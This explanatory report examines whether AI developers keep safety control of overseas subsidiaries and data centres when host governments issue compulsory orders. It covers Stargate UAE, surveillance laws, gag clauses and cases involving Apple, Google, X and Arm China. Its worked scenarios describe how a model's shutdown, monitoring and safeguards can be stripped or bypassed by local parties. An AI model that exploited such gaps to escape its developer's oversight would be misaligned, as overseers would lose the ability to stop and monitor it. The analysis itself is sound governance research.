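# Can AI developers keep safety control of overseas subsidiaries when a host government orders otherwise?

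## What developers place abroad and what a government can demand

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and sets the terms on which other people use them. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell in many countries, where they often have a few salespeople or a contract with a local cloud company, and sometimes a data center that runs a copy of the model. The host government can give orders to the people who work in the data center and enforce those orders with penalties.

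The parent is the company at the top of the group, which trains the models and sets safety policy. Its home state is the country whose law governs it. The host state is the foreign country where the developer operates, and the local entity is the developer's subsidiary, joint venture or operating company there. The parent's central safety policy specifies which models may run, for what uses, and with what safeguards and monitoring. A conflict arises when the host state orders the local entity to break that policy.

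How much trouble a host government can cause a developer depends largely on where the model's weights are. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, stored as very large computer files. Anyone with a usable copy can run and alter the model without the developer's help.

### From a sales office to a joint venture

A sales or research office exposes the least. It has staff, laptops, contracts and a bank account. OpenAI, for instance, has a head of enterprise for the Middle East and North Africa, quoted in tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. A government can question or fine such employees, but they cannot hand over weights they cannot access. Research offices carry more risk because a researcher may be able to log in to the parent's systems, which exposes the login to the host government wherever the machines are.

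Next comes a model served from abroad. Customers in the host state send their requests over the border, and the answers come back. The government can now threaten revenue by blocking the service, and it may be able to reach customers' data. OpenAI's terms show how far data and weights can come apart. In OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, the company offers to store customers' conversations and files in any of ten regions, but it promises to run the model locally in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In Japan or India, then, a government could find saved conversations on local disks and no weights anywhere nearby. (OpenAI may of course have chips in those countries without promising anything about them.)

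When a developer uses a leased data centre in the host country, the model weights cross the border, and the developer or a cloud provider acting for it runs its own systems in someone else's building. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), which compares four American AI deals in the Gulf, describes Microsoft running its Azure cloud in data centres owned by G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The landlord may be close to the government. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

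Microsoft and G42 signed an assurance agreement that provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, but its text is secret. The terms that Chavez could piece together concern US export law, security standards and keeping American technology away from China. None of those terms deals with an Emirati order to Microsoft.

In a partner-operated cloud, a local company runs the developer's or cloud provider's technology under licence, so the people operating it do not work for the parent company. Chavez found that some G42 systems that use Microsoft technology, but that Microsoft does not operate, appear to fall outside the assurance agreement. The separation is more complete in Saudi Arabia, where Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, is to own and run data centres that use Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia is a supplier and has no closely guarded model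 at stake, but a model developer that signed the same deal would be entrusting its model entirely to Humain.

In a joint venture, the local partner also holds shares and usually board seats, so it can obtain information and block decisions. The Gulf deal closest to a joint venture is the "AI Zone" that Amazon's cloud business and Humain are jointly funding with more than $5 billion. Amazon will operate the cloud, Humain will build and run language models, and neither company has said how they divide the ownership.

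This ranking is rough, because a joint venture that only sells subscriptions exposes less than a wholly owned data centre that stores the newest model weights.

### Stargate UAE

The most prominent project of this kind is Stargate UAE, a cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi. It is planned to draw 1 gigawatt of electric power, within a campus planned for 5 gigawatts. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes it as the first Stargate site outside the United States and the first deal under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that aims for ten partnerships in its initial phase, so the arrangement may well be copied elsewhere.

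Who controls the Stargate UAE cluster depends on the layer. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), the announcement on the Emirati president's website, G42 is building the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia is supplying the chips. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The division of operating duties was less settled. Chavez expected the American firms to run the AI systems and the Emirati side to run the facility, but the details of who governs what were still pending in October 2025. A month later, G42 (2025) announced that its own compliance framework, which it said had US approval, would govern the chips.

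If Epoch AI is right about the chips, OpenAI will run its models on hardware owned by a company that the host state's national security adviser controls, in buildings that the same company built. This leaves OpenAI considerably more exposed than an ordinary lease would, where the tenant owns the computers.

This is only now starting to matter because the site is close to entering service. On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that none of its capacity was running, and projected 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt in about January 2028. On 8 December Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting the tests that come before service. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Reuters' sources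 expect the later phases of the 5-gigawatt campus to be spread over several sites. G42 responded that work was going as planned.

The US government has eased its controls on chip exports to the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for G42, subject to security and reporting conditions (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). A July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American AI companies with their UAE subsidiaries receive such chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names the two Emirati companies as G42 and Core42. They must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep the privilege.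 If G42 becomes a US company, the likely owner of Stargate UAE's chips will also be subject to American law, though the chips will still be in Abu Dhabi.

### Weights already abroad

OpenAI put model weights in the UAE without waiting for Stargate UAE. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer, requires the weights to be loaded in a chip's memory, so a promise to run a model inside a country is also a promise to keep a working copy there. OpenAI has promised local inference to eligible business and education customers in Europe since 16 January 2026, according to the dated update in its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), and in the UAE since August 2026 at the latest. "Europe" here means the European Economic Area plus Switzerland, 31 countries in all. OpenAI does not specify which of them holds the machines, so customers cannot tell from the terms which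 government could send officials to the site.

The Emirati service was running while Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE at zero, so those copies must be on other machines in the country. Some of those machines may be Microsoft's. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Microsoft had licences to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to the UAE and was using its chips there to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. Read literally, this means Anthropic's weights are also in the UAE, on machines Microsoft operates. A developer can evidently be exposed in a country through a cloud provider, even without a local entity.

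The evidence is thinner for the other large developers. Freifeld lists Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI among the American companies that are now allowed to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, but that permission does not show that any of them runs a closely guarded model there.

### The four powers that make up safety control

Safety control is the practical power to enforce the central safety policy at a site, including the power to stop the model. A parent company can own every share in the local entity and have a signed contract that entitles it to switch the model off, and still be unable to do so because police are stopping the engineer with the key card.

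It helps to split safety control into four powers, since a parent can lose one and keep the rest.

**Choosing the weights** means deciding which models to send to the site. OpenAI has used this power in the UAE. At the end of August 2026, an earlier version of its help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed only GPT-5.2 for the UAE, although the newer GPT-5.6 family already existed. By late October, GPT-5.5 and one member of the newer family, GPT-5.6 Luna, were available there. The reason may simply be a shortage of chips, but whatever the reason, nobody in Abu Dhabi can seize a model that OpenAI hasn't sent there.

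**Setting the safeguards** covers everything that keeps the model from doing what the policy forbids. The developer builds some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the weights, including filters that screen questions and answers, standing instructions, and rules on who gets an account. An administrator can change these outside safeguards quickly. Removing a trained refusal usually takes more work, but anyone with the weights can attempt it.

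**Watching use** means seeing what customers do with the model, so that the parent notices abuse. Data residency makes this harder because it is meant to keep what customers type inside the country. OpenAI's terms allow account data, usage statistics and logs without content to leave the region. From these, the parent could tell that an agency had sent a million requests overnight, but not what it had asked. The terms on storage do not settle whether staff abroad may also read the stored conversations.

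Stopping the model is the last resort. OpenAI says that checking users' logins and routing their requests may happen outside the region even when the model runs inside it. If that is how the Emirati service works, OpenAI could stop it from California by refusing to pass requests on. But the data center's owner can also stop it by cutting the power, so the parent's ability to switch the model off proves little unless it can do so when the host state wants the model to keep running. Refusing requests also leaves the weights in place, so anyone who can read them and has chips to run them on can restart the model without OpenAI's login system.

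### Three orders to an invented company

Suppose a parent company, P, trains its models at home and owns a subsidiary, S, in another country. S has 40 staff and one data centre, which holds the weights of one of P's models. P's engineers at home choose the model, set the safeguards and monitor the logs. Most of S's staff sell the product or support customers, and a few maintain the machines. S then receives a letter from the host government.

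In its letter, the government could order S to make the model answer something it now refuses, or refuse something it now answers. Such an order targets the power over safeguards. S may be able to comply by editing a filter, or it may need P's engineers to retrain the model, in which case S can comply only as far as P is willing to help. Developers also adapt products to a country by agreement, as with the UAE version of ChatGPT, so a change in behaviour does not by itself show that a government compelled it.

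The letter could order S to hand over the weights. If S can comply, P loses all four powers over that copy at once and cannot get them back, because the government can copy the files as often as it likes. P keeps control only of its other copies.

The government could instead use the letter to order S to disregard the central safety policy. For example, S might have to keep serving a customer whom P has banned, stop sending logs to P, or ignore P's instruction to shut the model down. The order would leave the weights and filters unchanged, but P could lose its power to monitor how the model is used and to stop that use. This might be the easiest of the three orders for S to obey, since much of it requires only inaction.

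An order is "hostile" if it conflicts with the parent's safety policy. A hostile order may still be legal and well intentioned, and the model may be no less safe if the subsidiary obeys it.

Suppose that after a bombing, the interior ministry orders S to remove the filter that stops the model from working out who wrote anonymous posts. The ministry wants to find those responsible, and a court has signed a warrant. P's policy bans this use because P reasonably fears that the same tool would be used to find dissidents. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by the think tank CSIS, recounts a Wired article on years of hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and a firm called DarkMatter, with journalists and human rights activists among the targets. Most people who worry about foreign control of AI have an order like this in mind, and obeying it would weaken the safeguards.

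The host state's safety agency might instead order S to switch P's model off until it passes a test for whether it helps people make biological weapons. P has already cleared the model under its own policy and thinks the test is a waste of time. This order is hostile in the same sense, because it takes the choice of weights away from P, even though obeying it would make the safeguards stronger.

The host state may have good reason to want control even when no safeguard is in dispute. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said at the launch of Stargate UAE that the project would let every Emirati government agency connect its data to the most advanced models. A government whose ministries all depend on such a system would be careless not to ask what happens if a foreign company turns it off, and P would ask the same in its place. From the host state's side, a technical lock that lets P defy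 the interior ministry gives a foreign company control over that system, and P could use the same lock against the safety agency.

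## How host governments compel a local company and its staff

If the interior ministry's letter is only a request, S can refuse. A compulsory order is a legally binding demand from a state, and the company or its staff face penalties if they disobey. Most governments already have laws that let them issue such orders. Legislators wrote many of these laws with phone calls, emails and encrypted messages in mind, so whether an order can reach a model's weights or behaviour often depends on how broadly officials and courts read an old definition. (Emergency laws that let a state take over the whole company go further, and the US CLOUD Act reaches data that American companies hold abroad.)

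### Laws that require technical help

Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows a British minister, in practice the Home Secretary, to give a company a technical capability notice, which obliges it to be able to help agencies carry out surveillance warrants. The notice can require the company to provide facilities, change the security of its service, or remove encryption that the company itself applied. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must approve the notice before it is given.

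Only postal and telecommunications operators can receive a notice, but the term "telecommunications operator" is very broad. The government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) includes providers of web email, cloud services and any service that helps people create, manage or store communications. A company whose chatbot drafts and saves users' emails would plausibly qualify, and a notice could then cover the conversations it stores. A notice seems less likely to cover the model's weights, because notices exist to support warrants, which are mostly for people's communications and data.

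Britain also has the national security notice, which is looser. With a Judicial Commissioner's approval, a minister can use it to require any steps the minister considers necessary for national security and proportionate. The code's examples include providing a service to an intelligence agency and refraining from something the company would otherwise do. The main limit is that a minister cannot use a notice to get around the need for a warrant. A minister could perhaps use one to make S keep serving an intelligence agency that P has banned. According to the code, these notices go to operators in the UK, so a developer that opens a British subsidiary exposes itself to an order it might have avoided by serving Britain from abroad.

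The minister enforces either notice by asking a civil court for an injunction. There is no fixed fine, but anyone who defies an injunction risks punishment for contempt of court. A company can ask the minister to review the notice. The review normally takes up to 180 days and involves a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner. During the review, the company need not carry out the disputed parts, but it may not make changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants, such as introducing stronger encryption.

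Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 covers anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, which includes every large chatbot. Agencies can order a company to use an ability it already has, and the Attorney-General can order it to build a new one. When the Act passed, a company that refused risked a fine of about A$10 million. Orders can include modifying a service, so the Act comes closer to covering model behaviour than section 253 does. The Act bars orders that would build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or other electronic protection, but a model's trained refusals are probably not electronic protection in that sense. A company can challenge the lawfulness of an order in court, but not its merits.

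Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government or a state government order whoever is in charge of a computer to give access to it, decrypt what is on it, or hand over information stored there. The permitted grounds range from national security to the investigation of any offence. Model weights are information stored on a computer, so the wording would cover them if a developer kept a copy in an Indian data centre. Anyone who refuses can go to prison for up to seven years. The order doesn't need a judge's approval, but a committee of officials reviews it afterwards, and a company can petition a High Court.

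### Intelligence duties, licences and local offices

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. The law doesn't list the kinds of help the state may ask for, so on a plain reading they could include handing over weights, altering a model or lending an agency a login. People who obstruct the work face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect the lawful interests of organisations, and Chinese officials cite this when foreigners object to Article 7. Anyone who thinks an agency has broken that rule can complain to the agency's superiors or to other state bodies, but the law does not set up an independent court to hear the complaint.

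A government can also control a model's behaviour openly, by licensing it. Under China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values", and regulators can ask the company to explain its training data. The penalty is usually losing the right to operate, and regulators can have a foreign service blocked. A company can in principle challenge these decisions in an administrative court, but in practice a developer that dislikes the terms stays out of China, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

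The last type of law requires foreign companies to have a presence in the country, so that there is someone to punish. Russia's "landing law" of July 2021 requires foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to open a branch, office or subsidiary there. Companies that refuse face escalating restrictions, from a ban on advertising to slowed traffic and finally a block. Brazil requires internet companies to have a legal representative in the country. DW's *Brazil may soon shut down Musk's X after deadline expires* (2024) gives the ordinary reason for this rule, that a court needs someone to notify and someone qualified to act on its decisions. These laws do not let the state extract weights or alter a model, but they give it a person against whom it can enforce other orders.

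### How headquarters could stay unaware

Many of these laws contain a gag provision, which forbids the recipient of an order to disclose it. Under section 255 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, for example, a British subsidiary could be forbidden to tell its American parent about an order.

The minister must consult the company before giving a notice, and the two sides normally agree on who will receive it. If they can't agree, the government picks a senior executive. A technical capability notice can go to a company abroad, and officials can deliver it to that company's British office. It matters a great deal whether the minister addresses the notice to P or to S, because headquarters won't know about a notice addressed to S.

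The gag then bars S and everyone who works for its business from revealing the existence or contents of the notice to "any other person" without the minister's permission. P owns S but is legally another person, so on a literal reading S's managing director cannot tell P's general counsel about the notice.

S can ask for permission. The code lists people whom the minister might let a company tell, including its lawyers, its regulators and a system operator who is helping to carry out the notice. A parent company is not on the list, although the list ends with any other circumstances the minister approves. If the order needs P's engineers, say to retrain a model, the minister has a good reason to let S tell them. If S can obey alone, the minister has much less reason. Unfortunately, the orders S can obey alone include some of the worst from P's point of view, such as editing a filter, withholding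 logs or copying the weights, if S's staff have the access to do it. (British law may not authorise all of these, but another country's might.)

Most of S's staff might not know either. Under the code, a national security notice could require a company to keep a pool of trusted staff for sensitive services. An engineer in that pool could maintain a special version of a system for years while colleagues and P's safety team assumed the work was routine maintenance. P would have to discover the change through its own monitoring, which is difficult if data-residency terms keep the content of conversations inside the country.

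A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews or extends it, but Section 255 sets no end date for the duty to keep it secret. In Britain the minister enforces that duty through the civil courts, whereas in Australia an unauthorised disclosure can carry a five-year prison sentence. India's rules and China's intelligence law also require secrecy.

There is no public case of a subsidiary hiding an order from its parent because of a gag, though a successful gag would keep such a case from becoming public. The best-documented order under the British Act went to the parent company, and the gag kept the parent's home government uninformed.

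### Britain's orders to Apple

Advanced Data Protection is an optional iCloud setting that keeps the keys to most of a customer's stored data only on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even with a warrant. In January 2025 the Home Secretary ordered Apple to provide a way to access it. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered users worldwide and required Apple to remove the protection where this was "reasonably practicable".

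The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February, and Apple withdrew the setting from the UK later that month. Computer Weekly wrote that Apple withdrew the setting rather than comply, while Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thought Apple had effectively complied. Both can be partly right, because without the setting Apple holds the keys to British customers' backups and can answer a warrant for them, but the withdrawal did not open the accounts of customers elsewhere, whom the original order also covered.

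Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, wrote on 25 February that she had not known of the matter until the press reported it. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) reproduces part of her letter. More than a year later, Apple still needed British permission to discuss the matter with American officials. Two members of the US Congress complained in a letter, quoted by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), that Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff but had forbidden the company to discuss the details with Congress.

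Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases about surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the hearing secret. The judges refused, calling such secrecy "a truly extraordinary step", and in April 2025 they published Apple's name and the subject of the case.

The order changed because of pressure from Washington. President Trump likened the British demand to something "you hear about with China". In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data. The Financial Times then reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, which Computer Weekly described as covering only British users. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". American diplomacy had protected American customers but left British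 customers in roughly the same position as before.

Apple sued again in July 2026, this time over a demand that *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) described as covering only UK users. The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed, but the tribunal confirmed it on 19 November 2026. According to *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026), this was the first time a court had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the British government's wishes.

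The ruling was fairly narrow. British judges normally accept a minister's view of national security unless it is irrational or legally flawed. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that they now defer only where they have confidence in how the government reached its view. In this case, newspapers had cited government sources when reporting that the order existed, and the Home Office offered little detail about its search for the leak. The judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings, so official confirmation would tell an enemy almost nothing new. They kept the order's contents secret.

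The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. The hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that the Act may not let a minister regulate the security features a company offers its customers. New British users still cannot turn the setting on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), by the anoni.net community. Existing users will have to turn it off, though Apple has not set a deadline.

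The government has a serious argument. Its spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that online storage should be no different. The spokesperson added that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Many people who worry about AI would agree if the government had ordered a safeguard added to a model.

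### The Navalny app

In September 2021 Russia was about to hold parliamentary elections. Allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, had an app that told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Apple and Google offered it in their Russian app stores.

Meduza (2021) reported that Roskomnadzor, the state censor, first ordered the companies on 19 August to disable access to the app. Its legal ground was the app's connection to Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, which Russia had outlawed. The companies left the app up for four weeks.

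The state then increased the pressure. On 16 September, the day before voting began, company representatives met with a commission of the upper house of parliament but could not say whether their employers would remove the app, according to Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and App Store* (2021). A Roskomnadzor official said the companies might face fines. A Russian lawmaker who was also an officer of the FSB, the security service, threatened local employees with prosecution, according to an Interfax report cited by RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. Sources told the New York Times that the authorities had named specific Google employees.

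Six months later, Miller and Menn (2022) gave the most detailed account of the private threats in a Washington Post investigation of the Kremlin's pressure on American technology companies before the invasion of Ukraine. AppleInsider's *Russian agents threatened Apple and Google employees over protest vote apps* summarises their findings. Agents went to the homes of the companies' executives in Moscow and told them to have the app removed within 24 hours or go to prison. Google moved its executive to a hotel under a false name, hoping other guests and security guards would provide some protection. The agents came to the hotel room and repeated the deadline. The app disappeared from both stores within hours.

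Apple and Google removed the Navalny app on 17 September, the first of three days of voting. Apple also switched off Private Relay, which hides a user's internet address, in Russia, according to monitors cited in The Moscow Times' *Apple, Google Delete Navalny App on Day of Russian Parliamentary Vote* (2021). The Kremlin's spokesman welcomed the removals as "compliance with legal requirements". Leonid Volkov, an aide to Navalny, called it blackmail, according to *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* (Meyer, 2021).

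The threats of prison coincided with the threat of fines and the start of voting, so outsiders cannot be sure which one made the companies comply. Fines are an unlikely explanation, because the companies are wealthy and had refused for four weeks.

It probably did not matter whether the executives in Moscow could delete the app themselves, because their employers could delete it and the agents only needed to frighten those employers.

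### X in Brazil

Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice who had for years led investigations into online disinformation and attacks on the country's democracy, ordered Elon Musk's social network X to block certain accounts. X resisted, and in August 2024 it published what it said was a secret order from him. The document threatened X's representative, Rachel Nova Conceicao, with arrest and a fine of 20,000 reais (about $3,650) a day unless the platform fully obeyed, according to The Jakarta Post's *X closing operations in Brazil due to judge's content orders* (2024). The court would not say whether the document was authentic.

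X closed its Brazilian office on 17 August and removed its remaining staff, but kept the service running for Brazilian users, according to ABC News' *X announces suspension of Brazil operations*. Engadget's *X is closing its operations in Brazil immediately* (2024) quotes Musk as saying that the order would have required X to break Brazilian and foreign law in secret. With no staff left in Brazil to arrest, X seemed to have escaped enforcement of the order.

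Moraes then used the rule on legal representatives, giving X until the evening of 29 August to appoint a new one. X let the deadline pass. The next day he ordered internet providers to block X across Brazil, and set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who used a virtual private network to get around the block. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, to cover X's unpaid fines. He treated X and Starlink as part of one economic group, although they were separate businesses. On 2 September a panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the block.

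X gave in within weeks. In mid-September the court took about 18 million reais from the X and Starlink bank accounts and unfroze them. X blocked the user accounts Moraes had listed, obeying the orders it had left Brazil to avoid. It also reappointed Conceicao as its representative and paid the remaining fines, bringing the total to roughly 28 million reais (about $5 million). Moraes let the service return on 8 October.

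### Employees as leverage

Democracies use staff as leverage too. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, because the company had not handed over WhatsApp data. He spent 24 hours in jail, according to CEPA's *Be alert Russia may be coming to get you*, before an appeal judge ordered his release. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, said it did not have the messages the police wanted.

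Dzodan's arrest suggests that a developer cannot fully protect itself by giving local staff no access to the weights. This precaution stops S's engineers from secretly copying the weights, but the police could still hold an engineer until P sends the weights. Officials also may not believe an engineer who says that they are out of reach.

Pressure on staff works partly because it is fast. Apple can contest the British notice for years because the government enforces it through civil courts and no Apple employee is in jail in the meantime. Google's executive had 24 hours, too little time for an appeal to be much use even if Russia's courts had been willing to rule against the security services. Dzodan was lucky that an independent judge acted the next day.

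Even where courts are independent, a company may have nowhere to appeal. In Brazil, X's dispute was with a member of the country's highest court, and his colleagues backed him. In Britain, the tribunal can rule against the minister and has done so on secrecy, but Apple has not yet won a ruling on the order itself.

Bringing everyone home removes the threat of arrest, but Brazil could still put pressure on X through its users and Starlink's money. An AI developer with a data centre in the host country would be in a worse position. X could close its office in a day and leave little behind, but if P evacuated S's 40 employees, the machines and the weights would still be in the building.

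## What a parent company legally controls in a foreign subsidiary

P owns every share in S but cannot simply tell S's staff to ignore the interior ministry. Its shares mostly give it a right to vote. P's votes appoint S's directors, the directors appoint the managers, and the managers instruct the staff. At every step, P relies on someone in the host state to recognise its decision.

### From shares to staff

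A parent company's control starts with the share register, which shows who may vote. A court in the host state can correct the register or suspend a shareholder's votes. In 2025, a Dutch court suspended the votes of the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia.

P then uses its votes to choose directors, whose names go on a public register of companies. Britain's registrar, Companies House, used to accept almost any filing. It can now query or reject one, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' guide *Corporate governance for UK group companies and subsidiaries*, and since 18 November 2025 every new director has had to pass an identity check. Skipping the check may delay or block the appointment. Parliament wanted to stop fraud, but the rule could also hinder P if it needed to replace S's whole board overnight.

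When the directors appoint a new manager, banks and officials have to accept that person's signature. If the old manager won't leave, the new one may need a court order, and then police or bailiffs to enforce it.

Staff normally obey whoever controls their pay and workplace. In many technology companies they also take instructions directly from headquarters, so the parent's engineers might message the subsidiary's engineers all day without involving the subsidiary's board. This works well as long as nobody objects. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises British subsidiaries to have the parent act through formal shareholder decisions and to keep records of them, because the subsidiary's directors are legally responsible for what it does.

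Registrars and judges usually handle this paperwork impartially, and the parent company's control over its subsidiary is then as reliable as the parent's lawyers assume. That control is much weaker when the host state has a stake in the outcome.

### Whom the directors serve

In 2019 the OECD asked governments how their laws treat directors of companies that belong to a group. Of the 45 jurisdictions that answered, 35 said that a director owes loyalty only to the company on whose board he or she sits, according to the OECD's *Duties and Responsibilities of Boards in Company Groups*. They include Britain, the United States, France and China. Ireland said that a director nominated by the parent may consider the parent's interests while they match the subsidiary's, but in a conflict "must, without exception, act in the interests of the company".

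A subsidiary's directors owe their duties to the subsidiary, so they have to consider how a ministry's order affects it. Defying the order could lead to fines, the loss of a licence or prison, and the directors must also obey local law themselves. An instruction from the parent to defy a lawful order does not bind them. The parent could fill the board with its own executives (a mirror board), but they would owe the subsidiary the same duties.

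The same duty can help P. If the order would ruin S's business, S's directors have a good reason to challenge it in court, and P can pay for the lawyers.

ICAEW's *Subsidiary Board Governance in Groups* (2016), a guide from a British accountancy body, says that international financial groups would rather not have subsidiary boards with real power, but local regulators insist on them. Such a board cannot abandon the group's strategy, but it must push back if it thinks the strategy is too risky for the local business. A host state that wanted more influence over AI developers could also require their subsidiaries to have such boards, without seizing anything.

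The other ten jurisdictions in the OECD's survey have special rules for groups, and some of those rules give the parent much more power. In Portugal, a parent can issue binding instructions to the board of a wholly owned subsidiary, even ones that harm the subsidiary, and directors who obey are not liable for the result. In the Netherlands, a company's articles can require directors to follow the shareholder's general guidelines on certain subjects, but directors should ignore guidelines that conflict with the company's interests. In New Zealand, the articles can allow directors to put the parent's interests first.

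France is among the 35, but its courts have softened the rule. Under the Rozenblum doctrine, named after a 1985 case, directors may let their company make a sacrifice for the group if the group has a coherent policy, the company gets something reasonable in return, and the sacrifice doesn't bankrupt it. The doctrine has not protected directors who acted on a formal instruction from the parent.

In Germany, P's control depends on which kind of company it sets up. The usual form for a subsidiary is a GmbH, a private limited company. Its shareholders can give the managing directors binding instructions by resolution and can normally dismiss them at any time. In an AG, a stock corporation, the management board runs the company on its own responsibility, and shareholders cannot give it orders. They elect members of a supervisory board, which appoints the management board and can dismiss its members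 early only for good cause.

The management board of a German stock corporation (AG) is normally independent, but a parent company can gain the right to instruct it through a control agreement. The shareholders of both companies must approve the agreement, and the parent must cover the subsidiary's losses every year.

None of these regimes lets a parent order a crime. A GmbH's managers must refuse instructions to break the law, and the Portuguese rule on binding instructions excludes acts that other laws prohibit. The right to instruct is most useful before the host government issues an order. If P expects one, it can tell a GmbH to delete the weights immediately, and the managers must do so unless some law already forbids it. An AG's board could object that S needs the weights to serve its customers.

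### Legal representatives and seals in China

Every Chinese company has a legal representative, one person registered with the state who can act for the company. It also has an official seal, or chop, which banks, officials and business partners generally treat as the company's signature. A manager who is the legal representative and holds the chop can open accounts, sign contracts and file lawsuits in the company's name, and can also refuse to stamp the form to replace him.

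China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, closed part of this loophole by having the incoming legal representative sign the application to register a change of legal representative. The local registry still has to accept the application.

### How Arm lost its Chinese venture

Arm is a British company that designs the processors in nearly all smartphones and licenses the designs to chipmakers. The Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2016. In 2018 Arm kept 49% of its Chinese business and sold the other 51% for $775 million to a group led by the private equity firm Hopu. The group included China's sovereign wealth fund and Shum Yip, a conglomerate that belongs to the Shenzhen city government, according to KrASIA's *SoftBank's Arm fires China head but unit says otherwise*. Randall (2021), a consultant who helps Western technology firms in East Asia, explained that Arm wanted the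 venture to look Chinese so that customers would not fear a foreign supplier cutting them off.

Allen Wu, an American citizen born in China, was the venture's chairman, chief executive and legal representative. After a whistleblower complained, Arm investigated him and concluded that he had hidden conflicts of interest. One concerned Alphatecture, his investment fund, which Randall says was attracting money that should have gone to a fund run by Arm and Hopu. On 4 June 2020 the board voted seven to one to remove him. Arm had appointed only four of the directors, so some from the Chinese side must also have voted for his removal.

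Wu stayed in his post after Arm announced his removal. Hours after the announcement, Arm China said in a statement that he was still in charge. Wu argued that the board meeting had not been properly convened. Caixin Global's *U.K. Chipmaker Arm in Boardroom Battle Over China Venture Control* (2020) quotes a Beijing lawyer who explained that the chairman normally calls meetings, but that a third of the directors can demand one and hold it without him if he doesn't respond. Arm therefore had a decent legal case. But Wu was still listed on the official register and still had the company seal, which Caixin Global reported would let him block any change to the register.

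Wu also controlled the building and the money. *Arm Loses China*, in IoT World Today, reports that he hired security staff who kept Arm's people out. He allegedly paid his legal bills from the company's account. He fired three executives whom the board had chosen to replace him. The board reinstated them, and Arm China, under Wu, sued the executives for the return of company property. Wu also had some votes of his own. PE Insights, citing the Financial Times, reported that he controlled almost 17% of Arm China through other firms. Two of those firms sued to overturn his dismissal, which apparently made him both plaintiff and defendant.

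Arm's side offered Allen Wu, who ran Arm China, tens of millions of dollars to leave, but he pulled out of the deal. In August 2021 Arm China declared itself "independently operated and Chinese-controlled".

SoftBank and Hopu had asked the Shenzhen authorities for a replacement seal in 2020 and waited well over a year. Wu had support from local officials in Shenzhen, according to *UK chip giant Arm's battle over ousting of China CEO escalates*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. Randall mentions speculation that he also had higher-level backing, but could not verify it. The national government did not publicly take his side, even after he published an open letter asking for its help. As far as outsiders can tell, Wu could stay in control without an official order as long as the registry left his name in place.

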